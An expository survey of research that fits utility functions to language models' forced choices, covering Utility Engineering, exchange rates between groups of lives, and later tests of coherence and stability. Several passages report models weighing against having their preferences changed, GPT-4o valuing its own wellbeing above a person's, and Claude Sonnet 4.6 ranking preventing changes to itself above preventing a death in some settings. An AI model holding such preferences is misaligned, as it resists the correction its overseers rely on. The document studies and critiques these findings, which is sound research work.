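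Researchers can also try to move a model's judgments towards human ones. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) uses human triplet judgments to score methods of steering, which change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Du and colleagues propose a similar approach using prompts that tell the model to attend to a feature, such as "red", that people use but the model neglects. A map made this way describes the model under that instruction. If the map matches human ones only after such a prompt, the match is evidence that the model can use the feature, but not that it normally does.

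### Shared structure or copied text?

Models and people may agree because both have learned structure that exists in the world. Robins and sparrows, for example, have a lot in common, and descriptions of them reflect this. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites the results of Du and colleagues as evidence that different systems share structure. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people's similarity judgments converge on the same relations for both images and language, and that features from language models predicted those judgments best.

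Alternatively, the models may be reproducing what people have written about similarity. Thesauruses list near-synonyms, art books include colour wheels, and psychologists publish their data.

Because the human ratings of pitch and consonants were new, a model can't have memorised them. It could still have drawn on text about these subjects. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it referred to octaves for the tones and to positions in the vocal tract for the consonants, which are standard textbook ideas.

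The same researchers found that GPT-4's colour categories depended on language. They asked people and models to name 330 colours in English and Russian. Russian has separate everyday words for darker and lighter blue, *siniy* and *goluboy*. GPT-4 most often answered *siniy* for 18 of the colours and *goluboy* for 33, while people most often answered *siniy* for 29 and *goluboy* for 26. The colour codes were the same in both languages, so the model must have learned the boundaries from how speakers use the words. GPT-4's training on images doesn't seem to have helped much, because its advantage over the earlier models was no larger for colours than for pitch.

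Simple word vectors point to a third possibility. GloVe, released in 2014, builds its vectors from how often words occur near each other. Its vectors correlated with human ratings at 0.643 overall in the experiment by Ogg and colleagues, and at 0.801 within categories, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.781. GloVe can't be repeating statements about similarity, because it doesn't represent statements. Much of the human map of familiar things must therefore be present in ordinary word use, without anyone having written the comparisons down. The task may have suited GloVe, though, because people rated how related the words were, and words like "cup" and "coffee" can be related without being similar in meaning. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) notes that older word vectors struggle with SimLex-999, a set of ratings of similarity rather than relatedness.

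Studdiford and colleagues repeated their experiment with 213 words for emotions, such as "dread" and "alienation". Instruction tuning was again a strong predictor of agreement, so their findings aren't limited to physical objects. But this result does little to help us choose between the explanations, because people often write about emotions and thesauruses cover them well.

The rocks are a better test because nobody has written comparisons of all 64,620 pairs of photographs, so a model has to extract features such as lightness and grain size from the images. It could still have learned from text which features people consider important. Ordinary word use probably accounts for most of the agreement on familiar objects, and models with vision can probably apply what they have learned to things no text describes.

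People learn from language too, so learning from text doesn't make a model's concept map less human. Marjieh and colleagues mention research suggesting that people blind from birth can have a rich understanding of colour. But learning from text does limit what agreement between a model and people can show. A model whose map comes from word use should agree with people on things they write about a lot, but it may not agree with them on things they leave unsaid.

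### What a high correlation can hide

A model's judgments can correlate highly with people's even when the model ignores a feature that people use. Suppose people judge dissimilarity by adding up differences on eight independent and equally important features, and a model ignores one of them. The correlation between the model's judgments and people's is √(7/8), or about 0.94. If the missing feature is colour, the model will still fail on every question where colour decides the answer. Conversely, Sanders and colleagues point out that two respondents who use the same features but weight them differently may have a low overall correlation.

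Averaging also hides disagreements. In the rock study, correlations between models and people were high for average similarities between types of rock, but modest for individual pairs of rocks. Noise in the human ratings probably explains much of the difference, but a model that recognised the types and missed the differences between individual rocks would produce the same pattern.

Correlation also doesn't reflect how respondents use the scale. GPT-4o rated the rocks as less similar than people did. A prompt that encouraged it to use the middle of the scale changed the spread of its ratings, but the new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.923 and gave almost the same map. This stability is useful for mapping, but the spread still matters to someone who wants to know whether a model would call two particular rocks similar.

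*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) measures two kinds of agreement between people and models. It uses 240 sentences, including idioms and slang such as "The food is gas", each rated on 40 questions. One analysis averages the ratings for each type of sentence and correlates people's averages with the models'. The other applies representational similarity analysis to the individual sentences. A model could match people's averages, for example by rating slang as informal, yet differ considerably from people in how it relates individual slang sentences to one another.

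## Utilities fitted to forced choices

This section returns to forced choices, this time to map a model's values rather than its concepts. Buchanan and Foster's portfolios differed only in return and risk, but a forced choice can compare any two outcomes that can be described in a sentence. In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues published *Utility Engineering*, a study of the choices 23 models made among 500 outcomes. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and many smaller open models. The researchers concluded that language models have value systems of their own, and some of the values they reported are alarming.

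### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a job as a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty, Japanese citizenship for a selection of AIs, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers presented two outcomes at a time as "observations about the state of the world" and asked the model, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer with only A or B. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1. They showed each pair in both orders and used the share of answers favouring an outcome as the probability that the model would choose it over the other.

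Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so asking about all of them would have been expensive. The researchers first fitted utilities to choices from a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often. They then repeatedly added pairs whose fitted utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, refitting the utilities each time. For the same number of questions, this method predicted choices more accurately than choosing pairs at random. It also concentrates the questions on close choices, where position bias tends to be strongest.

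The researchers fitted a Thurstone model with uncorrelated utilities. Each outcome has its own mean utility and its own standard deviation, whereas in Case V all outcomes share the same standard deviation. If x has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and y has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between them has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so x should be chosen 84% of the time.

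Position bias was common in close comparisons. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it picked whichever option was labeled A. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They argue that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always answering A when it has to pick a letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B in such cases. Averaging the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split and made the fitted utilities noticeably better at predicting new choices.

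This explanation fits the car example, but a model that always answers A may still have a mild preference. As in the earlier example of swapped options, averaging probabilities can make a real preference look like indifference, so the fitted utilities may understate small gaps.

### How orderly the choices were

The researchers tested the utilities on pairs they had left out of the fitting. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the outcome the model chose more often. Accuracy rose steadily with model scale, which they mostly measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This accuracy is better evidence for the order of the outcomes than for the gaps between them, because a prediction that the model will choose an outcome 51% of the time still counts as correct when the model actually chooses it 99% of the time.

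Circular preferences became rarer as models improved. The probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for coin flips. But this measure depends on how decisive the preferences are as well as how consistently they are ordered. If a model has a consistent order and follows it in 90% of answers for each pair, its answers about three outcomes will still form a cycle 9% of the time. If it follows the order 99% of the time, the rate is 1%. Post-training makes answers more concentrated, which may explain some of the fall in cycles.

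MMLU is also a problematic measure of scale because its questions have lettered options, just like the preference questions. A model that handles this format badly will tend to do poorly on MMLU and give erratic preferences, so some of the increase in coherence may come from better handling of the format.

Lotteries provide a stronger test because they depend on the sizes of the gaps between utilities. If receiving $100 has a utility of 2 and receiving nothing has a utility of 0, a coin flip between them should have a utility of 1. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each lottery and compared it with the average utility of its prizes. The mean error shrank as models became more capable, even when the prompt didn't state the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of individual Democrats winning, weighted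 by their chances. However, any sensible respondent will place a lottery between its best and worst prizes, which already limits the error, so the test is less severe than it sounds.

The researchers also looked for instrumental values, where a model values something for what it leads to. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states, such as working hard, and two final states, such as getting a promotion. In larger models, the utilities of the starting states were closer to those calculated from the utilities of the final states and the chances of reaching them. The match was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic chances, such as hard work making promotion less likely. This suggests that the models were using their ordinary knowledge of what leads to what.

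In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a museum in Boston. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. So the utilities also help predict answers to open questions, although this test didn't measure whether they predict what the models do.

Finally, the researchers trained linear probes to predict each outcome's mean and variance from a model's internal activity as it processed the description. In larger models, the probes' utilities predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. The network therefore contains the information needed to rank the outcomes before it compares them. A probe can't show whether the model uses this information when it chooses, or whether the information represents the model's own preferences or what people usually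 consider good.

### What the utilities favoured

As models became more capable, their utilities became more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much the same text. But the models they list are all chat models, and the similar methods developers use to turn base models into assistants could also explain the result. Running the experiment on base models would help separate the two explanations.

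To map political values, the researchers fitted utilities to 150 American policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. They also had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 political figures and party averages. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the respondents differed most. The first direction ran from left to right, and most of the models clustered on the left.

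The politicians on this map are Llama's simulations. They are at least plausible, since the simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's and 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's. They also show that one network can produce many different sets of utilities, depending on the persona in the prompt.

GPT-4o discounted delayed money hyperbolically, as people tend to, so each extra month of delay mattered less the longer the wait already was. Larger models generally chose against outcomes that gave an AI power through force. Their choices also weighed more heavily than smaller models' against having their preferences reversed in future, although the researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

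### Exchange rates

The study's best-known results compare the lives of different groups of people. The researchers wrote outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as a number of people in one country whom someone saves from terminal illness. They fitted a utility to each outcome as before, and then fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here a shows how quickly utility rises with the number of people, and b is the utility of saving one person, because ln 1 is zero. To find the exchange rate between groups X and Y, one sets the two curves equal. If they have the same slope, then

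Nₓ / Nᵧ = exp[ (bᵧ − bₓ) / a ]

Suppose the slope is 0.5 and saving one person from Y has a utility 1.15 higher than saving one person from X. Dividing 1.15 by 0.5 gives 2.3, and exp(2.3) is about 10, so saving about ten people from X has the same utility as saving one person from Y. The table shows how this exchange rate depends on the utility gap and the slope. The second column assumes a combined standard deviation of 1.

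| Utility gap | Chance of choosing Y when the numbers are equal | Rate at slope 0.25 | Rate at slope 0.5 | Rate at slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 64% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.70 | 76% | 16 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 1.15 | 87% | 99 | 10 | 3.2 |

A large exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between groups or from weak sensitivity to numbers. If a model's choices barely depend on whether the prompt mentions 10 people or 100, its slope will be small, and even a slight preference for one group will produce a huge exchange rate.

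Small errors in the gap also cause large errors in the rate. At a slope of 0.5, an error of 0.35 in the gap doubles or halves the rate, so 10 to 1 could easily be 5 to 1 or 20 to 1. Mazeika and colleagues report that the curves usually fitted very well, and they dropped any group whose mean squared error was above 0.05. A group at that limit has a typical error of 0.22, which at a slope of 0.5 has the same effect as multiplying the number of people by about 1.6.

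Uniform noise is less of a problem, because it shrinks the gap and the slope equally.

If the slopes differ, the exchange rate between two groups depends on how many people are saved. Suppose group X has U = 0.5 ln N and group Y has U = 0.6 ln N − 0.5. Saving one person in X is then worth as much as saving 2.3 in Y, but saving 1,000 in X is worth as much as saving only about 730 in Y, so the favoured group changes from X to Y.

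The researchers reported that GPT-4o's choices implied valuing one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and one atheist's life as much as roughly ten Christian lives. The choices also placed GPT-4o's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. The researchers note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

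A forum post, *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates*, lists the study's full ranking of countries for GPT-4o, from most to least valued: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. This is almost exactly the order from lowest to highest income per person, so GPT-4o may have been responding to poverty as much as to nationality.

### Are these real values?

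Mazeika and colleagues base their case on how well the results fit together. They argue that if a model only repeated scattered opinions from its training text, there would be no reason to expect one set of numbers to predict thousands of separate answers, satisfy rules about lotteries, appear in the model's internal activity, or predict its answers to open questions. All of these patterns are stronger in more capable models.

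One objection is that choices can fit a utility function without reflecting values. Any complete and transitive ranking has a utility function, because the analyst can number the outcomes from worst to best. For example, if a program always chose the option whose description came first alphabetically, its choices would never form a cycle, and its fitted utilities would predict almost every held-out choice. Those utilities would rank "An asteroid impacts Earth" near the top, but this would not be evidence that the program valued asteroid impacts.

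The study's other tests address part of this objection. An alphabetical rule would fail the lottery test and would also fail when the researchers translated the questions, whereas the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were highly correlated across seven languages. The models must therefore be responding to what the outcomes mean. But a model that ranked outcomes by how good they would sound to a typical writer could pass all of these tests, and so could a model playing a character. The tests are strong evidence that the models evaluate outcomes in an orderly way, but they don't establish that the models want the outcomes they rank highly.

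A commenter in the forum discussion *Does a LLM Have a Utility Function* raises a practical version of the objection, arguing that changing a system's utility function can make it safe only if that function is a distinct part of the system and not just an abstract description of its behaviour.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to change a model's utilities. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having Llama 3.3 70B answer each question as six people with profiles based on American census data, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's votes. The 8B model's agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Because the training worked on the model's answers, this result doesn't show that the model had a separate utility function to replace.

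Another objection is that choosing which observation implies a better state of the world, as the prompt requires, resembles choosing which piece of news one would rather hear. News that is good for one person can also be evidence of something bad for others. Suppose a respondent values all lives equally and learns that doctors in Dublin have saved someone from a cobra bite. This also suggests that venomous snakes may be loose in the city. The same news from an Indian hospital would not suggest a new danger, so the respondent could prefer it without valuing Indian lives more.

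Similarly, someone might prefer the news "you receive $30" to the news that doctors somewhere have saved a stranger. Doctors save strangers every day, so only the money is a surprise. This preference doesn't show that the person would let someone die for $30.

Defenders of the study can reply that people everywhere get terminal illnesses, so learning that someone in a particular country had one provides very little information. When both options involve saving lives, it is also natural to read the question as a choice between two groups. The word "implied" was deliberate, since preferences between states of the world are still preferences.

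The first reply does weaken the analogy with the snakebite, but the last is an important concession, because if the utilities describe whole states of the world, the results don't support the study's statement that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" ten American lives for one Japanese life. A model might prefer the news of a rescue in a poor country because the news suggests that medical care there is improving. An experimenter could distinguish that kind of preference from a willingness to trade lives by stating in each option who dies as well as who survives.

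### Later fits on newer models

At least one newer model also makes coherent choices. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) applied the method to GPT-5.1 in December 2025. He wrote three scenarios for each of 48 principles of good teaching: one that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that broke it. GPT-5.1 compared all 10,296 pairs ten times each. Only 0.22% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, and the fitted utilities matched the model's majority choice in 92.79% of pairs. Both results are strong partly because a third of the scenarios described poor teaching, which made many comparisons easy.

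Autenrieth also surveyed 23 education experts. GPT-5.1 largely agreed with them where they agreed with one another, and differed where they were divided. For example, it favoured responding to learners' emotions, but of the 17 experts who answered a follow-up survey, only one preferred an AI that gives emotional support directly. Eight preferred one that notices stress and refers the learner to a person, and eight thought both approaches had a place.

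Other experiments found less coherence. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* used Bradley–Terry rankings of values to predict held-out comparisons, and accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gave seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models trade-offs designed for AI systems. It found meaningful coherence in only 8.3% of 48 combinations of model and category, and no detectable structure in 54.2%.

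These results don't necessarily conflict with *Utility Engineering*. A list that includes both kayaks and asteroid impacts contains many easy pairs. A model can order those consistently even if it has no settled exchange rates between important things, because exchange rates depend on the harder comparisons.

Exchange rates for newer models also vary between developers. The post about race and sex reports that Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that came close to valuing the groups equally.

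The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* covers models released in 2026, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It ranks people, companies and countries with questions such as whose growing influence the model would welcome more. Each model compares every pair once in each order and gives a brief reason before each choice. The dashboard converts the resulting Bradley–Terry scores to Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being chosen. The questions don't involve quantities, so the ratings can't be turned into exchange rates. The rankings also leave out comparisons in which the model refused to choose.

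*Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences* studied preferences over tasks a model might perform, rather than over outcomes. The task ratings for GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same signs but sometimes considerably different sizes. The rating of two tasks in sequence correlated with the sum of their separate ratings, roughly as expected if each task had its own value.

Utilities can be useful even to researchers who don't think models have values. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used them to measure the damage that further training does to a model. They trained models on invented documents to give the models new beliefs or habits, and fitted utilities to 500 items before and after. Their measure, decisiveness, is the average of |2P − 1| across pairs, where P is the fitted probability that the model prefers one item to the other. A 50–50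 pair scores 0, a 90–10 pair scores 0.8, and a pair that always goes the same way scores 1.

Training the finished Llama 3.3 70B assistant on the documents cut its decisiveness from 0.85 to 0.42. When the researchers instead trained the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the assistant, decisiveness fell only to 0.73. The fall may reflect weaker preferences or noisier answers, but the researchers wanted to avoid this side effect in either case.

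Two studies from June 2026 build on these fits. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether the utilities affect behaviour, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* tests whether they hold when the setting changes.

### Choosing between lives

Unlike these fits, *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's utilities with choices that people made between the same options. The researchers wrote 28 short biographies of fictional Americans and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. They showed people two lives at a time and asked which they would prefer for themselves. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to represent the adult population. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, either directly or after reasoning. The researchers ran the model before the human results were published,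 so it couldn't have memorised them.

| | Another person | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Approximate rate of agreement | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Correlation with own choice when asked again | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Estimated share of random answers | 30% | 9% | 6% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. People answered less consistently than GPT-5.4 and had different tastes, so this result doesn't show that the model understands people better than they understand one another. Abdel Haq and colleagues separated the two effects by assuming that a respondent answers at random a share ν of the time and otherwise follows a fixed preference. Two answers from the same respondent to the same question then have a correlation of (1 − ν)². For people, this correlation was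 0.49, so ν is about 0.30.

They estimated that, without this noise, an average of 80% of people would prefer the same life in a pair. A model that always knew the majority's preference would have a correlation of 0.38 or 0.39 with individual choices, so GPT-5.4 came fairly close to the maximum. They estimated that it correctly inferred the majority's preference 86% of the time when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so the true figures could be quite a bit lower.

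The researchers also calculated exchange rates by dividing each detail's effect on choices by the effect of income. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it valued a longer life 44% more than people did, relative to income, and avoiding hardship at work 32% less. When it reasoned first, it valued a longer life 126% more than people did and avoiding hardship 75% more. Exchange rates are hard to measure precisely, even in an experiment designed for the purpose. With nearly 30,000 choices, the standard error on the 44% figure is still 24 percentage points.

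GPT-5.4 did better on the lives as a whole. The researchers estimated, in terms of income, how much people and the model valued everything else in each biography, such as family, hobbies and career. The human values explained 84% of the variation in the model's values when it answered directly, and 58% when it reasoned.

The prompt described GPT-5.4 as an adult American, so these choices show what the model predicts such a person would prefer. They are good evidence that a model can learn a fairly accurate scale of human values from text. They also weaken coherent utilities as evidence that a model has its own values, because a model that only predicts people can also produce orderly choices and plausible exchange rates.

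GPT-5.4's knowledge seems to be mostly about the average person. Telling it each respondent's age, gender and family situation, and even their attitudes to risk, money and a long life, changed its choices but hardly improved its agreement with that respondent.

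## Whether fitted values survive a change of question

Most of the utilities in the last section came from questions that gave the model two outcomes and had it answer A or B. As *LLMs Contain Multitudes* notes, Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held when they changed the language, phrasing, capitalization or option labels, or put unrelated text before the question. But in all these checks, the model was still choosing between the same outcomes. Later experiments changed the answers a model could give, the outcomes it compared, or the task it was doing when it chose. A scale that describes something stable in the model should stay much the same across these changes.

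### Letting the model decline to choose

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) retested GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country, using the same 11 countries as the original study. They asked the model to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another. One version of the question allowed four ratings, from strongly preferring A to strongly preferring B. The other added "No preference" in the middle. They asked about every pair in both orders, three times, at a temperature of 1.

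With four ratings to choose from, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as before. With five, it answered "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries got the same score.

The four-point scale exaggerates slight leanings because its mildest rating, "somewhat prefer", is a sixth of the scale from the middle. But the leanings remained after the researchers averaged over both orders of the options, so position bias can't explain them. GPT-4o may be indifferent, with some minor association deciding its answer when it has to choose. Or it may favour some countries but have learned in post-training that "no preference" is the proper answer about human lives.

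The strength of the original preferences doesn't show whether the fitted values would survive a change of question. A tuned model can settle on one answer without any strong reason, as Gemma 3 did with the number 17. So even if a ten-to-one exchange rate means the model chooses the favoured country about 87% of the time when the numbers are equal, it may not have a strong reason for that choice.

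Khan and colleagues always compared one life with one life. An experimenter could learn more by offering the neutral answer in choices between unequal numbers of lives, such as two Americans or one Nigerian. A model that values lives equally should save the two Americans, and a model that values one Nigerian life as much as ten American lives should save the Nigerian. A model that avoids the subject should still say it has no preference.

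Smaller changes to the format also had large effects. Khan and colleagues gave 180 international survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the answer in words instead of a number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

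### Stated priorities and choices in dilemmas

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested neutral answers on 24 models. They took 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice, from LitmusValues, an earlier test, and ranked each model's priorities in two ways. For its stated preferences, they asked the model which of two conflicting values should take priority. For its revealed preferences, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions, such as reporting a lie or letting the lie continue in order to save a life. They counted each choice as a win for the values that supported it. These preferences are "revealed" only in a loose sense, since the model is still answering questions about made-up situations.

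The model had to pick a side in the forced version of each task, but in the expanded version it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depended. Models gave one of these neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the expanded questions about stated preferences.

Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers and calculated the rank correlation between each model's two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

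| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral allowed | Forced | Generally higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 16 values is typically within about 0.26 of zero, so Llama's 0.2 is no better than chance, while 0.7 is clear agreement. Mahajan and colleagues argue that forced answers mix firm priorities with arbitrary ones, and that dropping the neutral answers leaves the firm ones. If so, a model can have some real priorities without a complete ranking.

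Dropping neutral answers can also distort a ranking. The 16 values form 240 ordered pairs, and the researchers asked about each pair in five wordings, so each value appeared in 150 of the 1,200 questions. Suppose a model takes a side on privacy only twice and favours it both times, while truthfulness wins 120 of its 150 questions. Privacy then ranks above truthfulness, with a win rate of 100% against 80%. Counting each neutral answer as half a win would put privacy at 51%. Mahajan and colleagues decided against keeping the neutral answers because doing so would produce many ties.

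A shortage of data could explain the low correlations in the last row. The researchers left out models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model that was neutral exactly 99% of the time would provide only 12 stated preferences, or 30 choices in dilemmas, to rank 16 values. The correlation could then be near zero even if the model's priorities were the same in both tasks.

They also put each model's stated ranking in its instructions and told it to follow that order in the dilemmas. This rarely brought the two rankings closer and often moved them further apart, including for the Claude models.

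### Value ladders

If someone prefers A to B, improving A shouldn't make them switch to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built a test on this principle in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 outcomes from the list in *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. This gave them 100 seven-step "value ladders", each with the original outcome on the fourth step. An online summary from their laboratory, MINT, shows a ladder about ten minutes of happiness. It starts with "a faint flicker of contentment" and ends with happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt.

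When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. They asked each question 20 times, half in each order, at a temperature of zero. For each alternative, this gives a curve with seven points. Here is an invented one:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
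|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the ladder's outcome | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Each step is better than the last and the alternative stays the same, so the curve should never fall. This one falls between steps 3 and 4, so it fails the test. Across 16 set-ups (the same model with and without reasoning counts as two), an average of only 59.5% of curves never fell.

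The test is very strict. The invented curve falls only by the difference between 9 answers out of 20 and 8. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also used a milder measure, the share of the variation explained by the closest curve that moves in only one direction. In the example, that curve is 0.425 at both steps and explains 99.8% of the variation. The average for the real curves was 93.2%. This is slightly generous, because the researchers used the better of a rising and a falling fit, and coherence requires a rising curve.

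Noise alone could make a coherent respondent fail the strict test. If the true shares rose evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 and each point came from 20 independent answers, the measured curve would fall somewhere at least 70% of the time. The real answers were not independent, because a model mostly repeats itself at a temperature of zero, and Ajayi and colleagues report that the shares were usually close to 0 or 1. This reduces sampling noise, but when two options are nearly tied, a slight change in wording can switch nearly all 20 answers at once. The paper describes two checks on whether noise could explain the falls but gives no results for either, so it is unclear how many of the failures are real.

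A real fall is not always a contradiction either. MINT describes the failures as cycles, in which a model prefers step 4 to step 3, step 3 to the alternative, and the alternative to step 4. A cycle requires the curve to drop from above 50% to below 50%. In the invented curve, the alternative beats both steps, so there is no cycle. The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted also allows some falls, because each outcome has its own standard deviation. Suppose step 5 is 1 unit better than the alternative, with a combined standard deviation of 1, and step 6 is 1.2 units better, with a combined standard deviation of 2. Step 6 has the higher utility, but it beats the alternative only 73% of the time, compared with 84% for step 5.

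The test is too lenient in another way, because a completely flat curve passes. A model that chooses the alternative at every step gets a perfect score. This affects how to interpret the gain that Ajayi and colleagues found when models reasoned before answering. The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
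|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the strict score in five of the six models, and by a lot in the GPT-5.4 family. But it lowered the share of curves that trended upward in all six, so part of the gain may come from curves that became flat. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest strict score and the fewest upward trends, and its average curve was notably flat.

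The results don't support the claim that coherence grows with capability. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning, and the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored only 10.1%, which MINT takes as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many characters. But the researchers read this model's probabilities directly, and if they kept the exact figures, a drop from 0.412 to 0.411 would count as a failure, which could explain the low score more simply. The model's curves had a significant upward trend 87.4% of the time, a higher rate than for most of the other models.

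Some ladders may also be faulty. GPT-5.5 checked 146 of them, and the researchers kept only those it could put in the right order, which partly explains the 97.3%. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each step changed only the intended property. On this check, 9 ladders passed, 22 failed and 115 were treated as inconclusive. The researchers didn't remove the inconclusive ones for this reason. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared the happiness ladder with the alligator, its curve fell at steps 4 and 7. Step 4 is the original sentence, "A human is happy for ten minutes", which is much shorter than the steps on either side. The model may have been responding to the extra detail in the other steps as well as to the amount of happiness.

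### Choosing in the middle of a task

People mostly use language models for tasks, so a model may have to express a preference while writing something else. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* had models write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script that stated which option they preferred. In a fifth version, the question had no setting. The models could write up to 768 tokens before choosing. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

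In one experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, and the researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each setting. The overall order barely changed between settings, with an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings.

Both results can be true because a high rank correlation leaves a lot of room for local changes. If d is the number of places that an outcome moves, the rank correlation for n outcomes is

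1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

If all 50 outcomes moved four places in the ranking, the correlation would still be 0.96. Moves of that size would leave nuclear war far from a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but they can reorder the 14 outcomes about saving or extending lives in seven regions of the world. For Qwen3, the order of those 14 had a correlation of only 0.42 between the two least similar settings. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.96, but the correlation for Claude's order of sums of money fell to 0.60.

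Exchange rates were less stable. The researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero in each of the five settings, then divided one outcome's utility by another's. Averaged across the models, the largest of the five ratios for the median pair of outcomes was 2.47 times the smallest. This factor ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some changes in ranking would also worry a developer. For six of the seven regions, Claude ranked preventing changes to itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three settings.

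The factor of 2.47 compares the two most extreme settings for each pair of outcomes. The average factor between two settings was 1.55. Some of the variation must be estimation error. If five estimates of the same ratio were each typically off by 15%, the largest would be about 1.4 times the smallest. Ratios are especially unstable when the second outcome is close to "no change", because a rise in that outcome's utility from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the ratio. These are ratios of utilities, and converting the utilities into numbers of lives, as Mazeika and colleagues did, could magnify the same changes because their formula is exponential.

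A second experiment gives better evidence that the setting matters more than incidental changes. The models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has better vibes or a higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting made a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing the temperature.

All five models also shifted in the same directions. Compared with its own average, each leaned towards the richer countries of the Global North when asked without a setting, and towards the Global South in the video script. Earlier studies relied on the question without a setting, so their results may not be typical of other settings.

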